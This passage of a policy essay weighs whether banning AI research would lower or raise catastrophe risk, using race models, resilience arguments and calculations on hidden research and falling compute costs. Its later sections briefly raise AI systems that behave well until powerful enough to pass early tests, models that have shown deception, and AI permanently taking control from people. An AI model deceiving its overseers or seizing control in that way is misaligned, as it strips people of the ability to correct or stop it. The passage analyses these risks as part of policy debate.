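In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team ε × s × e/µ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

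s = µ / (e × n), so the chance of disaster = 1 − µ / (e × n)

If µ, the importance of skill, is larger than enmity (e) times the number of teams (n), every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity or a smaller role for skill. The table applies the model's formulas with µ set to 1, which means that abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest skill level to the highest.

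| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes risks to stay ahead. The race was always safest when teams knew nothing about their own capabilities or their rivals'.

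Hidden projects would be closest to the middle column, since each would know its own progress but not its rivals'. Whether that is safer than open competition depends on the other parameters. With two teams and moderate enmity, secrecy raises the risk from 42 to 56 per cent. With maximum enmity, secrecy makes no difference when µ is 1, but lowers the risk from 42 to 33 per cent when skill matters twice as much.

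A ban that replaced five open teams with two hidden ones would reduce the risk from 83 to 67 per cent if the teams were as hostile to each other as possible both before and after it. But if it replaced five moderately hostile open teams with two extremely hostile hidden ones, the risk would stay at about 67 per cent. The second case matters because the projects most likely to survive a ban may belong to rival states.

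The model also leaves out much of the argument about bans. All its teams have the same attitude to risk, so it cannot show what happens if careful people leave and careless ones take over. In the model, somebody always builds the AI, and the timing makes no difference. Each team also knows how many rivals it has, whereas a secret laboratory might not, and could race against a programme that does not exist, as Soviet biological weapons scientists did.

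### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society to withstand harm from AI than restrict who can build it. They recommend better software security, tighter controls on the materials for biological weapons, mandatory accident reporting, and whistleblower protection. These defences work no matter who built the AI, even if it was a criminal group that ignored a ban.

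They argue that restrictions create single points of failure. If only a few companies can build powerful models, many products will depend on the same model, and a flaw in that model will affect them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have enough access to do deep safety research. Defenders would also lose useful tools, while determined attackers could train their own.

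In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a follow-up for the same institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Restrictions would therefore gain little time, and a government that relied on them would face worse damage when they failed. Kapoor and Narayanan cite programs that automatically search software for security flaws. These programs have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, but they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet had a painful period when teenagers could knock major websites offline.

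Much of this argument is about rules that limit AI to a few licensed companies. A ban on everybody would not leave the world dependent on one company's model. But the warning about false security also applies to a ban, because a government that believed it had stopped dangerous AI might neglect its defences.

People who fear superintelligence reply that resilience depends on having a chance to recover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage that Belrose quotes, says "we have to get things right on the first sufficiently-critical try". Nate Soares compares the problem to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. If an AI system could permanently take control from people, better software security might help prevent it, but nobody could learn from the failure.

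Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a catastrophe speculative, meaning its true probability might be zero. They expect that an AI system will have to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that its owners would shut it down if it misbehaved. But a system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, though they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can solve.

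Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that some of their own proposals, such as encouraging companies to release models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. Their other proposals would help whoever is right, and a government could adopt them alongside a ban. They suspect that governments have neglected such measures because the measures require money and cooperation from many agencies, while restrictions fall on a few companies and can look much easier to impose.

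### How much worse hidden work would have to be

A simple calculation shows what opponents of a ban need to prove. Assume that the danger in any year is the amount of research multiplied by the danger of each unit of research. Then:

danger with a ban ÷ danger without one = share of research that survives × how many times as dangerous each unit becomes

If 5 per cent of research survives a ban, the ban raises the total danger only if hidden work is more than 20 times as dangerous as open work. The first row of the table uses the share that seems to have survived in countries with legal restrictions on embryonic stem-cell research. The other rows cover Aaron Scher's guess at the share that would survive an international ban on AI research.

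| Research that survives | Hidden work must be more dangerous than open work by a factor of more than |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 1% | 100 |

Nobody has measured how the danger of hidden research compares with that of open research. The difference could be large, because separate problems multiply. If hidden researchers took twice as many risks, were half as likely to notice a fault, and did twice as much damage before anyone stopped them, their work would be eight times as dangerous. A ban that left 5 per cent of the research going in secret would then cut the total danger by 60 per cent, while one that left 40 per cent would more than triple it.

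On these assumptions, a ban is unlikely to do more harm than good if most people obey it, but it easily can if it is weakly enforced. Opponents of bans usually have weak enforcement in mind, while supporters imagine that most people would comply.

### If slow work still gets there

The calculation suits dangers that grow with the amount of research, such as test agents breaking into other companies' systems. It doesn't suit dangers that come from crossing a threshold, such as building a superintelligence that nobody can control, because a small group working slowly may still cross it eventually.

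Suppose open research would reach superintelligence in ten years, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. A ban cuts research effort to a tenth, so under the square-root rule described earlier, a hidden group would take about 32 years. Because the group is less careful, it has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The ban reduces the yearly danger by 70 per cent, since there is a tenth as much research and it is three times as dangerous. But it also triples the overall risk of catastrophe, in exchange for delaying superintelligence by about 22 years.

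Falling costs might bring the hidden group there sooner. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the computing cost of running a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Most of the fall comes from better algorithms, which a research ban should slow. But they estimate that chips alone improve about 1.5 times a year, which would bring the cost down to about $17 million in ten years even if algorithms did not improve. If a ban let chips keep improving, the computing needed to break it would therefore get less expensive every year.

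The value of the extra 22 years depends mainly on safety research. If such research normally halves the chance of catastrophe every ten years, and the hidden group uses the findings, the example gives the following results.

| Safety research during the ban | Chance of catastrophe when the hidden group succeeds |
|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 13% |
| Continues at half speed | 28% |
| Stops | 60% |

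Without the ban, the chance was 20 per cent, so in this example the ban lowers the final risk only if safety research keeps nearly three-quarters of its former speed. Safety researchers' discoveries also help only if the hidden group uses them, and a careless group might ignore a method that was slow or expensive.

Even if safety research stopped, the delay would have some value. The danger would arrive 22 years later, though people would also wait longer for any medicines and other benefits that AI might bring. Governments could use the time to strengthen their defences, and the police might find the group. If they had a 5 per cent chance each year of finding it and shutting it down, it would have only about a one in five chance of lasting 32 years. A secret state programme could be much harder to stop, even after other governments discovered it.

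A ban could also end before any hidden group succeeded. If legal researchers learned to build superintelligence safely in 20 years, they could build it first with far more people and computers, and the hidden group would no longer decide the outcome. But ending the ban would also be dangerous, because companies could make a sudden leap. Belrose calculates that if chips kept improving at their past rate, AI systems would run at least 16 times as fast after ten years. Ending the ban gradually would make the leap smaller but give hidden groups longer to catch up. Antra doubts that politicians would ever agree to end a ban, and officials who wanted to end it before a hidden group succeeded would have to guess how close those groups were.
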